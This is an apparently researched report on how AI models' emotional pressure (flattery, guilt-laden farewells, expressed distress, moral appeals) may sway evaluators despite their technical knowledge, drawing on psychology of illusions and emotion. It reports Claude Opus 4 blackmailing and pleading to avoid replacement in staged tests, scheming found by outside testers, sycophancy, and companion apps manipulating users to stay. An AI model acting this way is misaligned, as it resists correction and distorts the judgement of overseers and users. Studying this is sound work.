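# Why technical understanding does not reliably protect evaluators from emotional manipulation by AI models

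## Who evaluates AI models, and what emotional pressure they face

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots on these models and rely on people to judge the results. In this report, an evaluator is anyone whose judgement of a model affects how its developer trains it or whether the developer releases it. Evaluators know they are dealing with software, and many know in detail how it works, but some still report that a model flattered, charmed or upset them.

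Emotional pressure is any model output that pushes a person's judgement through their feelings, such as a compliment or a plea. A verdict is the rating, preference, report or launch decision that an evaluator records. Whether technical understanding stops emotional pressure from affecting a verdict is partly a question for psychology. It matters because developers use verdicts to shape their models and to decide when to release them to the public.

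### Four kinds of evaluator

Annotators rate, compare or label model outputs for pay. Each decision is small, such as choosing the better of two answers, but developers collect large numbers of them.

Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly so that its developer can fix the fault, and they decide what counts as a fault worth reporting. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixed workforce of salaried employees, outside vendors, crowdworkers and volunteers, including more than 2,000 people who attacked chatbots at a hacking conference in 2023. Red-teamers sometimes also work as annotators. In an early Anthropic project, several hundred untrained crowdworkers provoked the chatbot and assessed its replies for harm in their own conversations.

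Safety testers run planned assessments of what a model can do and tends to do. Some work for the developer and others work outside it. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version even internally. Testers may also spend many hours talking with a model. Anthropic brought in Eleos AI Research to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and Eleos staff manually conducted 259 interviews with it, largely about its apparent experiences and moral status.

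The people who approve a launch rely mostly on what others tell them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who answers for the company's safety policy, determine whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most automated tests of its ability to do AI research had reached their upper limit, so they relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to decide that point. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five answered that it likely could or already did. Anthropic went back to those five, found that they had misread the threshold or had grown more pessimistic on reflection, and recorded a count of zero out of 16. The decision depended heavily on the impressions of people who had worked with the model, though nothing suggests that emotion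 played any part.

### How a rating becomes behaviour

Annotators' verdicts reach the model through training from human feedback, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It has three steps.

First, annotators compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Next, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and in the usual formulation the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

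P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is usually a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

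The formula doesn't record why the annotator preferred A. Suppose annotators usually pick the more accurate answer, but sometimes pick the one that made them feel clever. The reward model then learns a score that rises with both qualities, and the last step pushes the language model towards both. One annotator's quirks mostly cancel out among thousands of others, but a weakness that annotators share stays in the reward model, which then applies it to answers that no person will ever read.

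A small amount of preference data can change a model's emotional manner. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) trained Google's Gemma model with direct preference optimisation, which uses preferred and rejected answers directly instead of training a separate reward model. They paired 280 frustrated answers to number puzzles with calm ones. One pass over those pairs cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%, and the model also became calmer on other kinds of question. An automated judge had scored the answers for frustration, so annotators' feelings played no part, and the researchers only tried making the model calmer.

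Mistaken rewards also have lasting effects on a model. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found maths problems with wrong answers in the key. In one, the area of a triangle was 24 square centimetres, but training had rewarded 48. The model repeatedly worked out 24 but kept writing 48, with outbursts in capital letters in between. That mistaken reward came from an answer key, but training would treat one from an annotator charmed by the model the same way.

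### Five forms of emotional pressure

In some documented cases, a person instructed or provoked the model. In others, training produced the behaviour, intentionally or not. In still others, nobody has shown what caused it.

Praise is the most familiar emotional pressure. Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the person it is talking to. More than a dozen biology experts red-teamed Claude Opus 4.6 to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and they listed "sycophantic behavior" among its limitations, alongside overconfidence and invented citations. Anthropic did not give a cause. The experts evidently noticed this flattery, but their list could not include any that worked on them unnoticed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts the best-known case, a GPT-4o update that the company began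 to withdraw three days after launch. Developers now track sycophancy from model to model. In June 2026 Anthropic called it "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, though slightly more replies had a discouraging or moralising tone.

Developers often deliberately give chatbots the kind of warmth that builds attachment. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) name OpenAI, Anthropic, and social apps such as Replika and Character.ai among those making chatbots friendlier and more empathetic. In their own experiments, described in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers trained models to be warmer, using instructions that called for answers that keep every fact but add reassurance, validation of feelings and an inclusive "we", as if to a trusted friend. The resulting models were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users'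 false beliefs.

Researchers can also adjust how warm a model is. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that increased or decreased a model's relationship-seeking behaviour by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. Every weekday for four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to the model at one setting or another. They were members of the public, but many evaluators spend at least that long with a single model. In October 2025, OpenAI added a test for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

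The clearest record of guilt appeals comes from companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then announce that it was leaving. They collected 200 farewells from each of six apps. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies tried to hold the user back, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Because longer sessions earn these companies money, the researchers take the contrast with Flourish as a sign that the appeals are there by design. But the study does not show whether somebody wrote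 them into the apps' instructions or they came out of training without anyone asking for them.

Google's models express distress most starkly. Soligo and colleagues gave several companies' models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with the larger Gemma model had reached at least 5 on a ten-point frustration scale, compared with fewer than 1% for any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. In one reply at the top of the scale, the model wrote that it was "BREAKING DOWN". Rejection triggered the behaviour, but the tendency seems to come from training, with no sign that Google intended it. When the researchers had models continue a neutral opening, the chat version of Gemma produced highly frustrated text in 6% of cases, compared with 2% for the version before chat training. In two rival model families, chat training reduced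 the rate to zero.

Ordinary users have also seen models express distress. Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot* describes Gemini repeating "I am a disgrace" more than 60 times. Anthropic found a milder pattern in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which grew more distressed the longer a user criticised them. Its later models mostly do not. When people used Claude Mythos Preview, negative emotion appeared in 1–2% of cases, nearly always when the model was failing at a task, and most often when a user was criticising it. Red-teamers and testers create these conditions as part of their job.

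A model may also express distress while asking for something. In staged tests at a fictional company, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 find emails showing that the company would soon replace it, and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the scenario allowed acceptable ways to avoid replacement, the model strongly favoured them, "such as emailing pleas to key decisionmakers". When its only options were blackmail or accepting replacement, it often chose blackmail. The set-up prompted the pleas, and Anthropic did not explain why the model pleaded. The recipients were fictional, but they held the same position as the people who approve or withdraw a real model.

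A moral appeal goes further than a plea because it gives the listener a reason. In each of three interviews Anthropic held before release, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it deserved a non-negligible degree of moral weight. Its requests included some form of memory, the ability to refuse interactions and a voice in decisions about itself. The interviewers had asked about these subjects, so the appeals were at least partly prompted. Training also contributes. Using a technique that estimates which training examples influenced a given output, Anthropic traced Claude Mythos Preview's reflections on its uncertain inner life largely to material written to shape the model's character. The company judged the model's attraction to the topic excessive and sometimes "overly performative". Such statements also change with context. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 put its chance of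 being a moral patient (a being whose interests count for their own sake) at 41%, then at 15–35% after it was given Anthropic's internal documents to read.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes fair from unfair influence by how it treats the target's reasoning. Rational persuasion is open about its goals, uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the case holds up under the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation influences people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts.

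The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to language models. Nobody has shown that anyone intended Gemma to produce despairing replies, and whether a model can intend anything is disputed. An annotator who rates a despairing reply too leniently still adds a skewed rating to the training data, even if the despair had no purpose. When judging evaluators, emotional manipulation is therefore best defined by its effect rather than by intent: emotional pressure that changes a person's belief or choice by bypassing their reasoning.

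Much emotional pressure falls outside that definition. Asked about the triangle episode, one instance of Claude Opus 4.6 argued that if such a system can suffer at all, one would expect it to suffer when what it computes conflicts with what something compels it to write. The argument may be wrong, and it may be moving, but a tester who weighs it and changes their mind has not bypassed their reasoning. Another tester might reach the same verdict only because the passage was sad, and the two written verdicts would look the same.

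Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish the harm of a manipulation attempt from the harm that results from it. They measure how often a model uses manipulative cues and, separately, how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift. The frequency of cues did not reliably predict the size of the shift. The tally of guilt-laden farewells therefore shows how often the apps applied pressure, but not how many people gave way. Measuring that requires human subjects. In September 2026 Anthropic classed its manipulation test of Claude Mythos 5.1 as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

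### What an evaluator might know, and what the knowledge might protect

"Technical understanding" usually means knowing how a language model is built and trained and how it produces text. Someone with this knowledge can trace Gemma's breakdowns to a stage of training. Even specialists' understanding is incomplete. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The finding makes "it only predicts words" a less complete answer than it sounds, though it falls far short of showing that the model feels anything. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that technical understanding is enough to spot risks, but the expertise they find missing is social, historical and linguistic.

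Unlike technical understanding, knowledge of intent means knowing that a system may be trying to influence you in the current conversation, whether the aim comes from a developer, a hidden instruction or the model itself. An engineer can understand neural networks thoroughly without knowing that a particular chatbot has been instructed to argue one side. The models in DeepMind's experiments had a covert goal of this kind. A user who can't explain what a neural network is may still know that a companion app makes money by keeping people talking.

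Neither kind of knowledge guarantees that people can accurately judge how easily they are swayed. Someone can lecture on how flattery works and still believe it works only on other people.

This knowledge might protect an evaluator's feelings, judgement or actions. An evaluator might feel no sympathy at all, or feel it and still assess the model correctly, or assess it correctly and then record a kinder assessment. De Freitas and colleagues observed a gap between judgement and action in a second study, in which 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a plain farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average. Those whom the chatbot told that it existed solely for them sent 0.93, and those whom it told that it had one more thing to say sent 3.60. The researchers then read 250 of the conversations in which the person had answered a manipulative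 farewell. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave but kept typing, often out of politeness. In the statistical analysis, curiosity and anger accounted for the effect, but guilt did not.

Evaluators can also feel emotion without it distorting their judgement. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teamers who report guilt and nightmares despite knowing that they face a machine, but this distress does not mean that their ratings are wrong. A tester can feel sorry for Gemma and still accurately rate its reply 8 out of 10 for frustration. Conversely, an annotator may notice no emotion and still repeatedly favour the answer that agrees with them.

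## Why understanding an appearance does not remove it

In 1889, the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described an illusion involving two horizontal lines of the same length. One line ends in ordinary arrowheads, whose fins fold back over the line, and the other ends in fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, even to people who have just measured both lines with a ruler. It is a known illusion, an appearance that persists after the person has learned that it is false.

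An evaluator's sympathy for a chatbot may persist in a similar way. Learning how a model produces text could correct the evaluator's beliefs about it without changing how the conversation feels. Whether the comparison holds depends on why the lines still look unequal and on how closely feelings resemble sight.

### Seeing without access to beliefs

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained the illusion by arguing that perception runs on specialised systems, or modules, that are "informationally encapsulated". An encapsulated system uses only its current input and the information it stores itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). The module for visual shape receives the lines and the fins but not the ruler's result, which the person holds elsewhere as a belief, so the lines look the same after they are measured.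 Fodor thought that forming beliefs works differently, because anything a person knows might bear on what they should conclude, so the ruler's result changes the person's belief at once.

Understanding what causes the illusion does not remove it, any more than measuring the lines does. According to one well-known theory, the visual system processes the fins as if they were the corners of rooms and buildings, and adjusts the apparent length for depth. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, point out that people who know this explanation still see unequal lines. Similarly, an AI engineer can explain where a chatbot's warmth comes from and may still feel it.

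The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999), defended a narrower claim about "early vision", the stage that builds a description of the surfaces and shapes in view. He called this stage cognitively impenetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs and goals can't alter its output in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword, by contrast, is penetrable, because a person who learns a relevant fact can change their answer to fit it. Pylyshyn accepted that knowledge strongly affects what people report seeing, but he argued that it does so by directing attention before early vision and by helping people identify and judge what they saw afterwards. If feelings work similarly, an evaluator's knowledge could guide what they look for in a transcript and how they assess it later, even if it didn't change their first impression.

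### What practice can change

Some psychologists have long thought that belief and desire affect perception more than this. Pylyshyn describes experiments from the "New Look" movement of the 1940s and 1950s, in which hungry people saw food more readily and poorer children overestimated the size of coins. Sceptics reply that many such experiments measured judgement rather than perception. In one experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who threw a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who threw a light one did. When later researchers told participants to report only how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared. The heavy-ball throwers had probably judged the target to be farther away because it was harder to hit.

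Slow change through long experience is harder to rule out. McCauley and Henrich know of no evidence that a new belief can immediately dispel the Müller-Lyer illusion, but they infer from a 1966 study of 17 societies that the surroundings in which people grow up affect how they see the lines. Some groups in that study, such as San foragers in the Kalahari, hardly saw the illusion. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, think this cultural explanation is almost certainly false. Other animals are prone to the illusion, as are people who were born blind and later gained sight, and the older cross-cultural results contradict one another.

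Feedback has a clearer effect. In *Nonequivalent roles for motor and visual feedback*, Brosvic, Farrelly and colleagues reduced the Müller-Lyer illusion by 38% by giving people visual feedback on their judgements. Training has had mixed results for the tilt illusion, in which surrounding lines distort the apparent angle of a pattern. In *Improved fidelity of orientation perception* (2020), training weakened the illusion for more than four months. In *Dissociable Processes for Orientation Discrimination Learning and Contextual Illusion Magnitude* (2014), it made people better at telling angles apart but left the illusion as strong as before, so people can evidently become more skilled at a task while keeping the bias that distorts it.

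Professional experience may help too. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and reporting radiographers with 107 students. Participants saw four illusions and judged which of two shapes was larger or longer. They were told to go by first impressions and not try to see through the trick. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks bigger when small circles surround it. On trials where this effect was misleading, the experts were right 49% of the time and the students 29%. The experts also did better on the Ponzo illusion, where converging lines distort apparent length (61% to 52%). On the Müller-Lyer lines, they did better only when the real difference in length was large (96% to 87%), and on the fourth illusion they did no better than the students.

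The experts resisted the illusions more than the students did, but the Ebbinghaus circles still fooled them about half the time. It is also unclear whether training made the difference. Radiography students did no better than psychology students, which counts against the idea that people who already resist illusions choose the profession, but that comparison included only 12 people per group. Among the experts, years of experience didn't predict resistance. Wincza and colleagues suggest that measurement explains the advantage. A radiologist who thinks a blood vessel looks too wide can immediately check it with on-screen callipers, but an evaluator who finds a chatbot sincere has no comparable way to check that impression.

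### Emotions that outlast a change of mind

A passenger may know that flying is safer than driving to the airport and still be terrified on the plane. In a 2003 paper, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson called an emotion "recalcitrant" when it persists despite the person's conflicting judgement.

Recalcitrant emotions are a problem for judgementalism, the view that an emotion is, or contains, a judgement about what matters to the person. Its best-known defenders are Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum. If fear includes the judgement that one is in danger, then the frightened passenger who believes the flight is safe also judges it to be dangerous. A judgementalist can accept this, since people do hold contradictory beliefs, but the passenger doesn't seem conflicted about whether the flight is safe and would readily bet on the plane landing.

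Perceptual theories, which Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet have defended, avoid the contradiction by comparing emotions with sight. Fear makes the flight appear dangerous, much as the fins make one line appear longer, and an appearance can conflict with a belief without being a second belief. Bennett Helm objected that this makes the passenger too reasonable. Nobody thinks it irrational to see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal, but most people, including the passenger, think there is something irrational about the fear. Michael Brady answered that a recalcitrant emotion also holds the person's attention on the supposed danger and inclines them to accept a view they have already rejected.

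Brady's point matters for evaluators because pity comes with a wish to help, which can influence a rating even if the evaluator never believes that the model is suffering. Lines that look unequal put little pressure on anyone to act. Emotions are also easier to change than the way the lines look. Patients who fear flying usually know the statistics already, and therapists treat them largely through repeated exposure, in which nothing terrible happens.

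Tamar Gendler proposed a separate kind of mental state to explain cases like these. Her 2008 paper *Alief and Belief* opens with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored platform high above the canyon. Visitors would hardly pay to walk on it if they thought it might break, yet many of them tremble. Gendler says they believe they are safe but have an "alief" with different content. An alief is a habitual cluster of a representation, a feeling and an urge to act, which a person's surroundings can set off directly. On the skywalk, the cluster consists of the representation of a long drop, fear and the urge to step back. Unlike beliefs, which change with evidence, aliefs change mainly with habit.

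Gendler also drew on 1986 experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a shop-bought box into two bottles, then labelled one bottle "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. Many were reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle marked as poison, although they knew it held sugar and had put the label on themselves. A tester who has deliberately provoked a model into pleading is in a comparable position, and Gendler's theory would predict that the tester feels some urge to comfort it.

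Some philosophers doubt that aliefs exist. Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino argued that the term covers several states that psychologists can already describe separately. Eric Mandelbaum argued that an alief with enough content to explain the behaviour is a belief. If Mandelbaum is right, the trembling visitor partly believes that the walkway is dangerous, and an engineer who pities a chatbot may partly believe that it can suffer, despite sincerely denying it.

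Fiction raises the same problem without any physical threat. Readers grieve for Anna Karenina even though they know she never existed, yet grief seems to require a belief that somebody has suffered or died. In 1975 Colin Radford concluded that such emotions are incoherent. In 1978 Kendall Walton denied that they are ordinary emotions. He described a cinemagoer who shrinks from a green slime on the screen but stays in the seat, and called this reaction "quasi-fear", part of a game of make-believe. Others, including Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll, reject the belief requirement and hold that vividly imagining someone's suffering is enough for real pity.

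The last of these views transfers most easily to chatbots, because a vivid complaint could arouse pity in someone who thinks it is fiction. Walton's view fits less well, because an annotator hasn't necessarily agreed to play along as the cinemagoer has. The cinemagoer also can't do anything about the slime, while an annotator can respond to a model's apparent distress by changing the score.

### Repetition and known falsehoods

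Like feelings, judgments of truth can go against what a person knows. Statements tend to seem truer when people have seen or heard them before, a pattern psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Researchers used to assume that it applied only when people didn't know whether a statement was true. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested that assumption in two experiments in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*.

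In one study, participants first read a set of statements, some of them false, and rated how interesting each one was. They then judged the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Half the statements were about facts most people know, such as which ocean is the largest, and half were about obscure ones. The first experiment ended with a test of what each participant knew. Repetition made statements seem truer even when the participant knew the correct answer. The researchers attributed this to fluency, the ease with which people process something familiar, and said participants were neglecting knowledge they had.

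They used the second experiment to compare two accounts of how knowledge and fluency interact. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that they rely on fluency, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have neither to go on. If people check their knowledge first, the chance that they call a false statement true is

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If fluency comes first and can pre-empt the search for knowledge, the chance is

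F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The two accounts' predictions differ most when knowledge is good. Suppose that K is 90%, G is 50%, and repetition raises F from 10% to 30%. Acceptance of the falsehood then rises from 5.5% to 6.5% on the knowledge-first account, and from 14.5% to 33.5% on the fluency-first account. The fluency-first account fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) modified the knowledge-first model, reanalysed earlier data and found that the two accounts fitted about equally well. It also reported two new experiments with 324 people, which included some statements that people very clearly knew to be false, and the results favoured the knowledge-first account. But Fazio's group had reported in 2019 that repetition affected judgements of even the most widely known facts,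 so the question remains open. The safest reading is that shaky knowledge protects people poorly and firm knowledge may protect them well. These studies used trivia with settled answers, though, and an evaluator who repeatedly reads the same claim about a model's inner life may have no equally firm knowledge to rely on.

### What people mean when they say a chatbot has feelings

A tester who says a model "is upset" might mean several things. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, sorts the attitudes behind such remarks into ten kinds, from pretence to delusion. The kinds differ mainly in how much the person relies on the claim in their reasoning and how firmly they hold it against contrary evidence.

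In strategic pretence, people talk as if a chatbot had feelings because it suits them. Peters's example is Replika, whose owners market it as a companion that "cares" but state on a help page that it is not sentient. Someone can also pretend for enjoyment, imagining that the chatbot is conscious as they might with a cartoon character. Acceptance goes further, because the person uses the claim as a premise when deciding what to do, though without judging it to be true. A red-teamer might accept that a model can suffer and keep abusive tests short as a precaution. People can accept a claim at will and for practical reasons, but they can't believe one that way.

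Someone with a full belief takes the claim to be true across different situations. Peters doesn't regard every such belief as biased. A newcomer who concludes from talking to a fluent chatbot that it is conscious has reasoned acceptably if they change their mind when shown contrary evidence, whereas a biased believer explains the evidence away. In-between belief, a term from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, falls between acceptance and full belief. It covers cases where it is wrong to say flatly either that the person believes something or that they don't. Peters imagines a user who sincerely says that chatbots are conscious but links them with words such as "unaware" in a rapid word-association test.

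The mismatch can also be reversed, as when a user sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious but still feels guilty about "hurting" one after insulting it. Peters interprets this as a conflict between an explicit attitude and an implicit one, which the person may not be able to report. But the guilt might instead be a recalcitrant emotion with no belief behind it, an alief, or embarrassment at one's own rudeness. Surveys can't separate these possibilities because, as Peters notes, studies of whether people think AI is conscious have relied entirely on self-report. For the same reason, an evaluator's statement that "it's only a program" is good evidence of what they believe on reflection but weak evidence of how they will react. Experiments on how people treat machines test the reaction more directly.

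Peters considers developers or data scientists blameworthy if they insist that a chatbot is conscious because it talks fluently or because the belief helps them promote a product, since they have the evidence against it and could bear to give the belief up. He is more lenient towards lonely or distressed users, even those who understand AI well, because giving up the belief might be very hard on them. His criticism applies to beliefs, so it doesn't make an engineer blameworthy for an involuntary pang of guilt. It also assumes that the evidence against consciousness is strong enough to make the belief unreasonable.

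### No ruler for feelings

Measuring the Müller-Lyer lines shows that they are the same length, but no comparable test can show that sympathy for a model is misplaced. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026), written by a Google DeepMind researcher in a personal capacity, argues that science cannot currently answer whether AI systems can be conscious. Researchers have no agreed theory of consciousness even for humans, and existing theories place its beginning anywhere from a few weeks of gestation to after birth. One theory may classify an AI system as conscious while another classifies the same system as unconscious. Some theories hold that consciousness requires a living body, which would rule out current models however they behaved.

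Asking a model whether it has experiences doesn't help much, because its denials are no more trustworthy than its expressions of despair. Models learn from human writing, which is full of first-person reports of experience, and developers then train them further on how to discuss themselves. Comșa quotes a flat denial from Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 and thinks training very likely produced it.

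Comșa concludes that agnosticism is the justified position but acknowledges that most experts lean against consciousness in current models. Industry leaders disagree about how much doubt remains. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In his 2025 essay *Seemingly Conscious AI Is Coming*, he warned that models will imitate consciousness well enough for people to campaign for their rights. On Suleyman's view, the appearance of consciousness that draws an evaluator's sympathy is known to be an illusion, and the only difficulty is psychological.

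Peters leans the same way, and adds that there is reason for suspicion because a company that expresses concern for its models' welfare may impress customers and investors. That is a reason to examine Anthropic's motives, but it has no bearing on whether the models feel anything. Companies that sell AI as a tool have a commercial interest in the view that models feel nothing. Peters also notes that a being could have experiences, such as seeing a white wall, without any of them being pleasant or unpleasant. Sympathy for a model that appears to suffer could therefore be misplaced even if the model turned out to be conscious.

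An evaluator therefore can't dismiss sympathy as an error the way a radiologist can dismiss a misjudged width. But uncertainty about whether a model is conscious doesn't make sympathy a good way to detect consciousness. Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated Gemma's outbursts of frustration through further training. A tester would probably have felt sorry for the model before that training and much less so afterwards. Nobody knows whether the training relieved any distress, removed only the expression of it, or changed nothing that mattered morally. The tester's sympathy would have fallen in all three cases, because it depends on what the model writes.

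How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the evaluator has to decide. When Eleos staff interviewed Claude Mythos Preview about its apparent experiences, they were assessing whether it might have feelings, and they had no independent measurement to correct their impressions. An annotator marking a geometry problem can check the answer independently, and a wrong answer is still wrong even if the model suffered while writing it.

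## How people respond to machines they know to be machines

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. It could answer "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them, so the program could keep a conversation going without any knowledge of the world.

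Ten years later, Weizenbaum wrote in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

This story supports the claim that someone can know a program is a program and still find it worth confiding in. It doesn't prove, as people often say it does, that understanding a machine fails to protect anyone from its charm. It concerns one person, and Weizenbaum told it in a book that attacked his colleagues' enthusiasm for AI. Watching someone write a program also isn't the same as knowing how it works. Nor does asking for privacy show that the secretary took ELIZA for a person, since people want privacy with a diary too, mainly so that nobody else reads it. When Weizenbaum suggested storing everyone's conversations so that he could look through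 them, users accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He took their anger as evidence that they were treating the computer as a person, but they had good reason to object whether or not they were.

### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University developed a theory, known as "computers are social actors", that would explain the secretary's behaviour. They argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so a few cues such as language or turn-taking are enough to set off a social habit. This can happen without any belief that the computer has feelings, so Reeves and Nass expected experience with computers to make no difference. Their participants used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs, yet they still applied social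 rules to the computers and afterwards denied it.

The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested politeness. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and then praised its own teaching. The students rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People usually judge someone more kindly when that person is the one asking, and the students did the same with the computers. The average rating was 5.6 out of ten when students answered on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when they answered on the other one, though each group had only ten students.

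In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original script closely. This time both groups gave an average of 5.7. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch had used a robot instead of a desktop computer to look for the politeness described in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), and their data didn't support it either.

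Heyselaar thinks the original effect depended on novelty. Students in the early 1990s mostly used computers for email and word processing, so a computer that tutored and assessed them was new. If so, people will eventually stop responding socially to chatbots too, perhaps within a generation. As support, Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation.

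The failed replication is strong evidence against the claim that everyone responds socially to every computer, whatever their experience. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the tutoring program contained as few social cues as possible. The program called itself "this computer", never used the participant's name and expressed no emotion, whereas a modern chatbot can say "I", offer sympathy and plead. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots because they give more social cues and are still new. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-repeat of an earlier experiment, partly supports this. A more human conversational style still made a company's chatbot seem more socially present, although the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier experiment.

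Heyselaar also mentions that participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data online. Both groups gave a score of 5.7, close to the 5.6 that students once gave to the computer that had taught them, but comparing raw scores across 30 years and two countries proves little.

If novelty explains these responses, an annotator who has read thousands of replies may respond less to the next one. That protection would come from familiarity, so an engineer who understood the model perfectly but rarely talked to it wouldn't have it.

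### Shocking a virtual woman

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that, and in one version 65% of them continued to the maximum. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues replaced the stranger with a computer-animated woman. Every participant knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

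The researchers recruited 34 staff and students at University College London. Each sat in a virtual-reality room with an experimenter beside them, read out word puzzles and pressed a shock button when the woman gave a wrong answer, which she did 20 times. Twenty-three participants saw and heard her throughout. She showed growing discomfort, protested that she had "never agreed to this" and slumped forward after the second-to-last shock. The other 11 saw her for a few seconds before a partition closed, and after that her answers appeared as text.

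All 11 participants in the text group gave every shock, while six of the 23 who could see the woman stopped early. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop at some point, compared with one in the text group. Heart rates rose significantly between the start and end of the test among those who could see her, but not in the text group. The difference was clearest at question 28, when the woman gave no answer. The rules told participants to count silence as a mistake, but those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before they said "Incorrect", compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again. Two participants later admitted that they had stressed the correct answers to earlier questions to help her.

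Knowing that the woman was artificial helped some participants continue, though it didn't prevent their distress. They said they had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening, and that only this allowed them to go on. Seventeen of the 23 participants gave every shock. A red-teamer who has to keep provoking a model that writes as if it were in pain may rely on the same reassurance.

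The groups were small, and five of the 12 people who had wanted to stop knew Milgram's study well, which may have influenced them. The woman in the text condition also never protested, so the experiment can't show whether written pleas, which are what most evaluators encounter, have less effect than a visible person in distress. Slater and colleagues suspected that very small cues might be enough to affect some people. In a pilot version, three people watched the woman sit through the test with no programmed signs of discomfort, and one of them thought he saw some anyway.

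### A robot that asks to stay on

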